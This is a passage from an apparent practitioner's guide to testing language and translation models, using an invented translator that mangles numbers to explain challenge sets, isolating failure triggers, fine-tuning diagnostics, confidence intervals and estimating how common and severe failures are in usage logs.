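| Invariance: an irrelevant change should not affect the answer | Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" leaves the rating alone | Changing who owes $1,100 leaves the amount alone |
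| Directional expectation: a change should affect the answer in a known way | Adding "You are lame" does not make the rating more positive | Changing $1,100 to $1,200 changes the Spanish amount to match |

Invariance and directional tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so developers can apply them to real requests that have no reference answers.

In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment models that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", all three failed at least 90% of the time. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, also failed many of the simple negation tests, although they were more than 91% accurate on sentences with negation in a standard dataset. The dataset's sentences probably contained other clues to the right answer.

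Microsoft's own team then spent about five hours using the method on its model, which had already been through many rounds of testing and repair. The team still found many faults it had not known about. It also reported that the method tested negation much more thoroughly than the team's special benchmark for negation did.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. Eighteen people with experience in language processing spent two hours each looking for faults in a version of BERT that decided whether two questions meant the same thing. Six had no guidance, six had the list of abilities, and six had both the list and the templates. The averages were as follows:

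| | No guidance | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants decided for themselves which faults were worth fixing, but the overall results were nearly identical when a new person rated the faults afterwards. Most of the gain came from the list. Templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40, but the number of faults rose only from 5.5 to 6.2. With six people in each group, that difference is too small to mean much. For general testing, then, thinking of the right things to test seems to matter more than having many examples of each. Templates may be more useful for isolating a trigger, since they hold the rest of the sentence fixed.

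Filling in templates automatically can produce unnatural sentences. One of CheckList's sentences ends "that this is an amazing staff", which few English speakers would write, and a model might fail on it for reasons unrelated to negation. Sentences from one template also share most of their words, so 198 of them provide much less evidence than 198 separately written sentences. If the invented translator fails on every sentence of the form "I paid $1,100 for the ___", the trigger could be "I paid". The developers should use several templates and read a sample of the generated sentences before testing the model on them.

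### Variants written by language models

A language model can write more varied cases than a template, but somebody has to check them. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, in which a language model proposes tests and a person decides which are valid and organises them. The person's choices then steer the model towards better tests. In the paper's experiments on eight tasks, people using AdaTest were five to ten times as effective at finding bugs as people using the methods of the time.

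The human check matters because a language model can write a good test sentence but supply the wrong expected answer. For the invented translator, the model might propose a sentence with $1,100 and give the correct Spanish as "1.100 pesos". A developer who accepted this would count correct translations as failures and could then look for the cause of a fault that didn't exist.

Developers can also train a model to write difficult cases, as Zogaj and colleagues did for translation in 2026. They trained Llama 3.1, a small language model, to rewrite each sentence from WMT's 2025 test set in several ways. Two older translation systems then translated the rewrites into Italian. Training rewarded rewrites that lowered the translations' scores on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. It also rewarded correct grammar and similarity to the original sentence in length and meaning.

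The average COMET score fell from 0.63 for the original sentences to 0.48 for the rewrites. Asking the untrained model for sentences that were harder to translate did not lower the score, which was 0.64 for its rewrites. Ten German speakers then rated German translations on a scale from 1 to 100, and their average rating fell from 56.5 to 41.3. This is good evidence that the sentences were hard to translate and did not merely exploit a flaw in COMET. Both translation systems were old, so it is unclear how hard the sentences would be for a current one.

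Rewriting did lower the average naturalness rating, from 67.1 to 60.0. With further training, the model learned to repeat a few phrases that reliably lowered the score, so often that "high high" became the most common word pair, with 1,965 occurrences. Zogaj and colleagues used an earlier version of the model to avoid this. They suggest that the overused phrases may point to things that translation systems handle badly, but they did not investigate this.

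Rewrites of this kind are useful for finding failures but are poor matched controls. One original sentence described a celebrity's attempt "to flog poshness to the little people" ("flog" here means "sell"). In the rewrite, she was "slumming it with the common folk", which changes the vocabulary, idiom and meaning at once. If a translation system failed only on the second version, nobody could tell which change caused the failure. A developer looking for a trigger should ask the language model to change one named feature and keep every other word the same, and can check the result with a program.

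### Cases where the behaviour should not occur

The variants so far test whether the translator preserves an amount when it should. Developers also need cases in which the opposite behaviour is correct. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude chatbot, it included both questions that Claude should look up, such as the weather, and questions that it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind could have produced a chatbot that searched for almost everything. The team had to revise both the instructions and the tests many times to get the balance right.

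For the invented translator, the second group would include "the 19th century" and "$3 billion", where the translator should not simply copy the digits. Without such cases, the developers might conclude that the translator fails whenever it changes a number's form, and try to fix it by making it copy every digit.

### From the trigger to the cause

Suppose the developers now know that the hypothetical translator drops the start of amounts written with a dollar sign and a comma. This could happen because its training data has too few such amounts, because the data has wrong translations of them, or because the model can't learn to handle them. Each cause needs a different fix.

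The practitioners Robertson and colleagues interviewed usually began by comparing the challenge set with the training data. They looked for poor coverage and for misleading patterns, like the association between hands and one image category. The invented translator's developers could search their training data for dollar amounts with commas. They might find 400, including 60 from a price list saved as a comma-separated file. The program that read the file treated the comma in each amount as the end of a column, so the Spanish "1,100 dólares" became "100 dólares". (Mexican Spanish, like English, uses a comma for thousands.) This would be a strong lead because it explains the exact form of the error. To confirm it, the developers would have to repair or remove those 60 translations, retrain the model and see whether the failure disappeared.

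Retraining can be expensive, and sometimes there is no such lead. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a cheaper experiment, which is to give the model a little extra training on cases from the challenge set and see how it responds. The developers first split the challenge set into a small training part and a test part. They measure the model's score on the test part and on its ordinary test set, continue its training with the small part, and measure both scores again. There are three main outcomes:

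| After the extra training | Likely explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge score rises to about the level of the ordinary score, which stays high | The original training data lacked such cases | Whether the model learned the general skill or a trick that works on this set |
| Neither score changes much | This kind of model has trouble learning to handle such cases | Whether more or better examples would help |
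| The ordinary score falls | The challenge set conflicts with the original data in some way | Whether the set tests what its designers intended |

Liu, Schwartz and Smith tried this on models that read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One challenge set added the words "and true is true" to the second sentence, which didn't change its meaning but misled the models. After training on 100 extra examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the original training data, a model called ESIM recovered over 90% of the lost accuracy and still did well on the ordinary test. The original data had evidently contained too few sentences of this sort. However, ESIM may have learned only to ignore that phrase, rather than to deal with irrelevant remarks in general. Testing it with a different empty phrase would help to settle this.

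By contrast, extra training on misspelled words hardly helped, even for a version of ESIM that read words letter by letter, and the ordinary score didn't change. Liu, Schwartz and Smith take this as a sign that the model has a fundamental weakness. That is a reasonable conclusion about ESIM with the amounts of data they tried, but they acknowledge that the amount might affect the result. A model that fails to learn from a few hundred examples might still learn from 100,000.

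The most instructive case was a set of questions about quantities, such as whether 350 pounds of cement is less than 750 pounds. Its designers had concluded that models could not reason about numbers. Yet after training on 100 of the examples, ESIM regained all the accuracy it had lost, while its score on the ordinary test dropped substantially. It could hardly have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith examined the set and found that three simple rules were enough to answer more than 80% of it. For instance, 35% of the examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and the correct answer to 95% of these was "neither". The extra training had probably taught ESIM such shortcuts, which then misled it on ordinary sentences.

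The same thing can happen when a set has a fixed layout. In a reading test called Adversarial SQuAD, the designers added a misleading sentence to the end of every paragraph. Extra training on 400 examples recovered more than 60% of one model's lost score, but its ordinary score fell by 7%. The model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) further examines this overfitting to accidental features of a challenge set and proposes changes to the method for question answering.

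Training on challenge cases can lower the ordinary score even when the challenge set is well made. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes a similar experiment on a model that judged statements about tables. Some of the challenge cases had altered facts in the table, so the model had to rely on the table instead of what it already knew. Training on 100 to 300 such cases improved the model's score on them but lowered its score on the original tests, possibly because background knowledge had helped on those tests and the extra training taught the model to rely on it less.

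The invented translator's developers could write 300 new sentences containing dollar amounts, translate them correctly, train the model on 100 and test it on the other 200. If the failure rate fell from 20% to 1% and ordinary translations stayed as good as before, they would know that the model can learn to translate these amounts. They would still not know whether the original data had too few examples or faulty ones, because good new examples could fix either problem. They should also include amounts that stay in other formats, such as "1100 dollars", so that the model can't succeed by adding a comma everywhere.

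Teams that use another company's model often can't train it. They could instead put a few correct examples in the prompt and see whether the failures stop. If they do, the team learns that the model can do the task when it has examples to follow, but learns little about the model's training data.

### Systems with several parts

Many products combine a language model with other software, and any part may cause a failure. In early 2025, Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on such products, including chatbots, legal research tools and software that turned doctors' conversations into notes. Seventeen had trouble turning test results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the "results-actionability gap".

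One reason was that the feedback was often too general. A woman who tried one team's chatbot said it seemed patronising, and the team accepted this but didn't know whether to change the chatbot's tone, persona, reply length or question order. Another reason was that even a precise score could have many causes. A product might search a collection of documents for relevant passages (a step called retrieval) and insert them into the model's prompt. A bad answer could then come from the search, the prompt, the model, one of their settings or a combination of these, and one data scientist asked which to change.

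Some teams gave up on diagnosis. One participant said it was sometimes easier to start again from scratch. Another described collecting scores for how well answers matched their source documents, with no plan for what to do if the scores were bad. The participants came mostly through professional networks and described their own work, so we can't tell from the study how common the problem is across the industry. But people in very small firms and large companies described similar difficulties.

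Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, measuring the effect, and recording each change with its date, its result and whether the team kept it. They also suggest that before building each part, a team should write down how it is most likely to fail, how anyone would notice and what they could adjust. This advice draws on what worked for some participants, and the researchers did not test it in an experiment. But changing one part of the system at a time follows the same logic as a matched control, which changes one feature of the input.

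Suppose the invented translator's developers build a second version around a large language model. For each request, the app retrieves similar sentences from a store of past translations and puts them into the prompt as examples. This version also gets 8 of the 40 short sentences with $1,100 wrong. The developers change one part at a time, restore it, and run the same 40 sentences again:

| Change | Wrong amounts in 40 sentences |
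|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Reworded prompt | 7 |
| Retrieved examples replaced with ones that a translator has checked | 0 |
| Different model | 3 |

The difference between 8 and 7 could easily be chance. The checked examples eliminated the errors, so the store probably contains bad translations that the model has been copying. A developer who had tried only a different model would have seen the errors fall from 8 to 3 and might have blamed the original model. But the new model may just copy the examples less closely, in which case the bad translations would still be in the store, causing occasional errors.

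Changing one part at a time can fail when two parts independently produce the same error. If the store contained bad translations and the app also cut off text before a comma, repairing only one would leave many amounts wrong. A team that undid each repair because it seemed to make little difference would miss both causes. When no single change works, the developers should try the most plausible repairs together, then remove them one by one to see which are necessary.

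## Estimating how systematic and how common the failure is

Developers who know what triggers a failure may still have no idea how often users run into it. People use the phrase "failure rate" for three different quantities, which can be hundreds of times apart:

| Rate | Meaning | Invented translator |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input failure rate | How often one input fails when the developers run it repeatedly | One sentence comes out wrong in 3 runs of 10 |
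| Failure rate in the set | The share of challenge-set cases the model gets wrong | 12 of 40 sentences, or 30% |
| Prevalence | The share of all real requests on which the failure occurs | A wrong number in about 500 of 100,000 requests, or 0.5% |

The developers wrote a new challenge set to test the invented translator's other suspected fault, swapping digits, which had turned 1,450 euros into 1.540. The set contains 40 unrelated sentences with amounts in euros, and the translator swapped digits in 12 of them.

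### Running the same input again

Those 12 failures could come from 12 sentences that always fail, while the other 28 never do. In that case, the developers should look for what the 12 have in common. Or every sentence could fail 30% of the time, with each failure depending on which words the model randomly chooses.

Running each sentence ten times would show which is closer to the truth. If every sentence had a 30% chance of failing on each run, the chance of one passing all ten would be $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, so only about one of the 40 would do so. If 28 passed all ten, the failure would clearly depend on the sentence.

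Many sets fall in between. Anthropic describes an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. It also describes two ways to summarise repeated runs. "Pass@k" is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works. "Pass^k" is the chance that all $k$ succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Pass^k is the better guide for a translator, because a user who can't read Spanish can't pick the correct translation from several.

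A model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness unless developers want to study the model at that setting. At a temperature of zero, a sentence that fails in 30% of ordinary runs might pass every time, so the test would miss a fault that users still encounter.

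### Why a challenge set can't measure prevalence

The translator failed on 30% of the 40 sentences, which the developers wrote because they expected it to have trouble with them. Most requests don't mention an amount in euros, so the log of 100,000 requests contains far fewer than the 30,000 wrong numbers that a 30% failure rate across all requests would produce.

OpenAI has published both kinds of rate for one real failure. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, describes a test of difficult conversations built around cases that OpenAI's existing models did not yet handle well. In the harassment category, 82.2% of GPT-5.5's responses were acceptable, so about 18% failed. On conversations broadly representative of ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's turns would potentially break its harassment policy. The failure rate on the difficult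 set was about 320 times that estimate.

The lower figure comes from rerunning recent conversations with the new model, a method that OpenAI calls experimental and sometimes significantly biased. Even if that figure were off by a factor of ten, the gap between the two figures would still be large. OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average traffic, and it repeats the warning in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It gives a similar warning about a test built from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, because those conversations are especially likely to produce more errors.

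A failure rate helps to estimate prevalence if the developers drew the cases at random from a group they can count. They drew their 100 sentences with dollar amounts at random from all the matching requests in the log, and the translator got 20 wrong. If the log has 600 such requests, about 120 of them probably have a wrong amount, which is 0.12% of all requests. The prevalence of wrong numbers must be higher, because this estimate leaves out euros, dates and all other numbers. The developers can't use the 40 euro sentences for even a partial estimate, because they made those sentences up.

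### The uncertainty in a failure rate

Even for sentences with euro amounts, 30% is a rough figure. Another 40 similar sentences might easily have produced 9 failures or 15. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated a study many times in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains.

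The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate $\hat p$:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 12 failures in 40 cases, this method gives a range from 16% to 44%. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped normal curve. It also calculates the standard error as if the observed rate were the true one, which can be badly wrong in a small sample.

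The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids that second problem. It includes every possible true rate $p$ for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from $p$ itself:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Squaring both sides and solving for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

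For the euro sentences, $\hat p = 0.3$ and $n = 40$, so the interval is

$$\frac{0.348 \pm 0.150}{1.096} \approx 0.18 \text{ to } 0.45$$

The developers can therefore be confident that the fault is systematic, since even 18% is far too high for a one-off error. But they can't tell whether it affects a fifth of such sentences or two-fifths. The interval accounts only for chance in which sentences they tested, not for grading mistakes, which need a separate correction, or for test sentences that differ from what users write.

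### When no case fails

The textbook method breaks down when nothing fails. In the experiment with dollar amounts, the translator got all 40 short sentences with "$1100" right. With $\hat p = 0$, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 40 sentences are enough to rule out the failure.

A simple calculation gives a more sensible limit. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

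$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a model passes all n cases, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 40 cases that gives 7.5%, and the exact answer is 7.2%. The translator could get "$1100" wrong about once in 14 sentences and still have about a 5% chance of passing all 40. It made one error on the 40 longer versions. The Wilson interval for no failures in 40 reaches 8.8%, a little higher because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

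The same rule applies to very large samples. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested OpenAI's models on about 100,000 conversations sampled at random from the WildChat collection. They note that a failure with a true rate of about 3 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A much rarer failure could easily not appear at all.

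### Which intervals work on small sets

A method for calculating 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true rate about 95% of the time. On real data nobody knows the true rate, so researchers check this with simulations.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, chose 100 true accuracy rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate too rarely, and even with 100 questions they contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals performed well at all four sizes.

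A Bayesian method did too. It starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then updates on the results. After 12 failures and 28 passes, the updated estimate is a Beta(13, 29) distribution, whose middle 95% is almost the same as the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method, and each takes a line or two of code with standard software.

Arawjo ran a similar comparison in 2026 for evalstats, a free program that picks suitable statistics for small AI tests. The simulated models had pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated tests for each combination of rate and size. The comparison included the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly draws new samples from the original results and measures how much the average varies. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true rate:

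| Method | 15 cases | 30 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |

The textbook method does worse here than in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, probably because more of the pass rates are close to 0% or 100%. A model that fails 2% of the time has a 74% chance of passing all 15 cases in a small test, and the textbook interval then has no width and misses the true rate. The bootstrap also fails, because resampling 15 passes can only produce passes. Challenge sets are especially prone to this after a successful fix, when few or no cases still fail.

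*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* calls the bootstrap a common way to calculate intervals. For pass-or-fail results on fewer than 100 cases, Arawjo's simulations are a strong reason to use Wilson's method instead. Arawjo also set evalstats to give no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

### Repeats and templates are not new cases

All these methods assume that the cases are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Suppose 12 of the 40 euro sentences always fail and the other 28 always pass. Running each ten times produces 120 failures in 400 outputs. Treating these as 400 separate cases would give a Wilson interval of 26% to 35%, much narrower than the original 18% to 45%. But the repeats add no information about any other sentence, so the wider interval is still correct.

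The correct approach, according to Miller, is to average the repeated results for each question and calculate the uncertainty from those averages. If the developers test $n$ questions $K$ times each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

Here $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and $V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the results for one question vary between runs. More repeats reduce only the contribution of $V_{\text{within}}$. In Miller's example, where the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, running each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

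Adding questions reduces both parts, so a new question is better than another run of an old one if it takes no more work. Repeating runs makes more sense when questions are hard to write. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method that uses disagreement between repeated runs to bound the estimate's error. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the method gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%, but each configuration had 1,100 outputs, many more than a small challenge set has.

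Variants of one template, such as "I paid €1,450 for the ___" with 40 different nouns in the blank, cause a similar problem because they share most of their words. If the results in a group always agree, the group counts as one observation.

Usually the results agree only partly. If the correlation between results from the same template is $\rho$, then $n$ cases in groups of $m$ are worth about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

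independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, four templates with ten variants each are worth about seven independent sentences, and 40 variants of one template are worth about two. With only one template, the developers can't even estimate the correlation, because they have no other template to compare it with.

Miller measured this effect on real tests using Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its standard error became 1.88 times as large. Related questions don't always cause a serious problem, though. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%.

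Whether cases count as independent depends on how the developers chose them and what they want to conclude. Abadie, Athey and colleagues argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) that this is essentially a question about the design of the sample or experiment. For example, the developers might fill the blank in "I paid €1,450 for the ___" with 40 nouns drawn at random. These are 40 independent cases if the developers want to know only how the translator handles that sentence, but a single example if they want to know how it handles euro amounts in general.

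Miller's formula for grouped questions is unreliable on small sets. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model designed for groups worked at every size. For a challenge set of 40, it is easier to avoid grouping by writing 40 different sentences.

### Estimating prevalence from the log

To estimate how many of the 100,000 requests have a wrong number, the invented translator's developers return to the rule that flagged 500 of them. The rule raises false alarms and misses some errors, so they check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged requests:

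| Group | Requests | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 60 | 300 | 251 to 345 |
| Not flagged | 99,500 | 1,000 | 2 | 199 | 55 to 723 |
| Whole log | 100,000 | 1,100 | 62 | 499 | about 350 to 1,025 |

Among the flagged requests, 60% of the sample were real errors, which suggests about 300 errors in the 500. Among the unflagged, the rate was only 0.2%, but 0.2% of 99,500 is about 199. The estimated prevalence is therefore

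$$\frac{500 \times 0.60 + 99{,}500 \times 0.002}{100{,}000} = \frac{300 + 199}{100{,}000} \approx 0.5\%$$

Dividing the 62 errors by the 1,100 requests checked would give an error rate of 5.6%, more than ten times too high, because the developers checked a fifth of the flagged requests but only about 1% of the others. Using the 500 flags as the number of errors would also be unreliable. It gives almost exactly the right total in this example, but only because the 200 false alarms happen to nearly equal the 199 missed errors.

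The main uncertainty comes from the unflagged requests. Each of the two errors found there represents about 100 in the log, so finding one more or one fewer would change the total by about 100. The Wilson interval for 2 errors in 1,000 runs from 0.055% to 0.726%, which is 55 to 723 requests. To get a range for the whole log, the developers can take the distance from each group's estimate to the end of its interval, square the two distances, add them and take the square root. The upper limit is

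$$499 + \sqrt{(345-300)^2 + (723-199)^2} \approx 1{,}025$$

The same calculation for the lower limit gives about 350. The prevalence is therefore probably between 0.35% and 1.0%.

Checking the other 400 flagged requests would hardly narrow the range for the whole log. Even if exactly 300 of the 500 turned out to be errors, the range would still be about 355 to 1,023. Checking another 4,000 unflagged requests would narrow it much more. If that brought the count to 10 errors in 5,000, the interval for the unflagged group would shrink to between 108 and 366. But a reader who gets through 100 translations in an hour or two would need at least 40 hours to check them.

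Setting aside requests that almost certainly don't have the fault takes less work. Suppose 80,000 of the unflagged requests contain no digits and no number words such as "eleven" or "billion". If the translator never inserts numbers, which can be checked with a quick search of the Spanish, the 199 errors must all be among the other 19,500. A random sample of 1,000 from these might contain 10 errors, which gives an estimate of 195 and an interval of 106 to 357. That is about as precise as checking 5,000 unflagged requests, with a fifth of the work.

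A second person should check every error found among the unflagged requests. If the first reader wrongly rejected one good translation in 200, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five good translations marked as errors and two real errors.

If the developers removed repeated messages from the log, they have to weight each remaining message by its recorded count when estimating prevalence. The interval applies only to this log, not to next month's requests. For example, a single shop that translates its price list every day could account for many of the errors, and if it stopped using the app, the prevalence could fall even if the translator hadn't improved. To estimate prevalence beyond this log, the developers should sample from several weeks and check how many different users the errors come from.

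### How many cases are enough

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It has seen teams put off testing because they think they need hundreds. Early in development, changes to an agent often have large effects, which show up even in a small set. Anthropic adds that detecting smaller effects in more mature agents may require larger and harder sets.

The right number depends on what the developers want to know. The next table gives the Wilson interval when 30% of the cases fail, and the rule-of-three limit when none do:

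| Cases | Interval if 30% fail | Highest plausible rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% to 52% | 15% |
| 40 | 18% to 45% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 22% to 40% | 3% |
| 300 | 25% to 35% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 27% to 33% | 0.3% |

Twenty cases are enough to show that a fault with a 30% failure rate is real, but too few to show that a fault is gone, because a model that still fails on one case in ten will pass all 20 about 12% of the time.

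For an estimate within a few percentage points, the developers need hundreds of cases. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, give the standard formula for a margin of error $\epsilon$ and an expected score $\hat m$:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,\hat m(1-\hat m)}{\epsilon^2}$$

An expected score of 80% and a margin of 5 points require about 246 cases. Halving the margin quadruples the number, so a margin of 2.5 points takes about 980. The formula uses the textbook method, so it works for planning sets of this size but not for scores close to 0% or 100%.

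Cost often limits how many cases a team can label. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a collection of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. A challenge set for a translator is far cheaper, but cost still matters if a team needs doctors to check translated prescriptions. The team might start with 40 cases and pay for several hundred more only if a more precise failure rate could change what it does next. If it would repair the fault whether the rate was 18% or 45%, the first 40 cases are enough.

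## Estimating the impact on users and setting priorities

The invented translator gets a number wrong in about 500 of 100,000 requests, but its developers probably have other faults to repair, and prevalence alone can't tell them which to tackle first. The practitioners interviewed by Robertson and colleagues gave priority to failures that affected many users, happened often or made for a bad experience. One also wanted to find the users for whom a product worked much worse than for everyone else. A usage log provides some evidence on each of these points, but with large gaps:

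| Part of the impact | What a log can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| How many people meet the failure | The number of accounts with a failed request, if the log identifies accounts | People who receive a translation but never use the app |
| Whether they notice | Complaints, and requests that a user rewords and sends again | Whether a silent user was satisfied |
| How severe it is | The text, and sometimes the app it came from | What the reader did because of the error |
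| Whether it falls on one group | Failure rates by app, topic or date | Groups the log doesn't record, and users who didn't opt in |

### How many people meet the failure

More users than requests can be affected, in percentage terms, because most people send more than one request. If 0.5% of requests fail and the failures fall evenly across users, someone who sends 40 requests a month has a chance of meeting at least one failure of

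$$1 - 0.995^{40} \approx 0.18$$

If most of the failures come from a single shop, very few users are affected, but that shop runs into them constantly. Developers can distinguish this from failures spread across many users only if the log shows which requests came from the same account, and teams often remove that information for privacy.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure how often users showed signs of distress, and ChatGPT may have responded well to many of them. OpenAI still had more than 170 clinicians help with this and related problems, so it probably did not rank problems by frequency. It also warned that small changes in method can greatly alter such low estimates. Even a very accurate test for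 a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and the same problem can arise when detecting rare conversations.

### Whether anyone notices

An error may only briefly annoy readers who notice it, but it can lead to a wrong payment if they don't. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what people notice, using 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. Visitors read a Spanish message with an English translation, which sometimes contained planted errors, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. Those who knew no Spanish did not notice any type of error, even odd English such as "a bristle instrument" for a string instrument.

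Misleading errors made people with little or no Spanish choose the wrong picture more often. The 36 visitors with good Spanish showed no significant drop in accuracy, but the study could have missed a small one with so few people. Nothing important depended on the choice, and people may check a medical letter more carefully, though that doesn't help much if they can't read one of the languages.

The sender also has difficulty noticing errors. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to give to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Participants were better at recognising good translations than bad ones. Their decisions improved when they also saw the Spanish translated back into English, so the design of the app affects how easily users notice an error.

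Complaints are a poor guide to impact if users don't notice errors. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations labelled as failures, the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong. This is partly because many users send one message and leave, so they have no chance to complain. Among longer conversations, the share was 50%, which is still enough to make complaints misleading.

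They also gave 2,000 of the old single-message requests to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The drop is good evidence of progress, but we can learn little about users from the high share of invisible failures, because no users were there to react to the new answers.

Ranking the invented translator's faults by complaints would favour those that people can see. A Spanish speaker will spot a missing question mark but has no way of knowing that a rent of 1,540 dollars should be 1,450.

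### How severe it is

Developers usually have to judge severity from the text, and the result depends heavily on who judges it. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had a new group of evaluators mark errors in part of a 2024 test of English-to-Russian translation, using nearly the same procedure as the original evaluation. The new group found an average of 1.68 major errors per passage, compared with 0.22 originally, and spent about two and a half minutes on each translation instead of 34 seconds. If a team has a careful reader assess one fault and a hurried reader assess another, the first fault may seem worse only because its reader was more careful.

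A written definition of a severe error helps, but it has to suit the product. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) used a standard scheme for marking translation errors but dropped its highest level, "critical". They thought the line between critical and major errors depended too much on context for a general evaluation. A product team knows more about the context. The invented translator's developers, for example, might call an error severe if it changes a price, date or dose and nothing in the Spanish would make the reader doubt it.

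They apply this to the 60 errors they confirmed among 100 flagged requests:

| English | Spanish | Severe? |
|---|---|---|
| "Take 15 mg at night" | "Tome 50 mg por la noche" | Yes |
| "Your appointment is on the 13th" | "Su cita es el día 31" | Yes |
| "The house costs $1,100,000" | "La casa cuesta 100 dólares" | No, because the reader would suspect a mistake |
| "We lost 31 to 13" | "Perdimos 31 a 14" | No, because it hardly matters |

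Twelve of the 60 errors are severe, which suggests about 60 severe errors in all 500 flagged requests, with a 95% interval of 35 to 99. The two errors found among the unflagged requests are too few to show what share of the missed errors is severe.

Judging severity and noticeability together is convenient here, but separate ratings would show whether an error counted because of its severity or its noticeability. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), a collection of English-to-German translation errors, has separate 1-to-5 scales for how harmful and how subtle an error is. Under its instructions, the grader should avoid 1 and 5 unless they are clearly justified. That would be a poor rule for setting priorities, since a team most needs to identify the extreme cases.

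### Whether it falls on one group

Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 requests come from an app that small businesses use for invoices, and that this app accounts for 200 of the estimated 300 errors among the flagged requests. Its users get a wrong number in 4% of their requests, compared with about 0.1% for everyone else. The average for the whole log would not show this difference.

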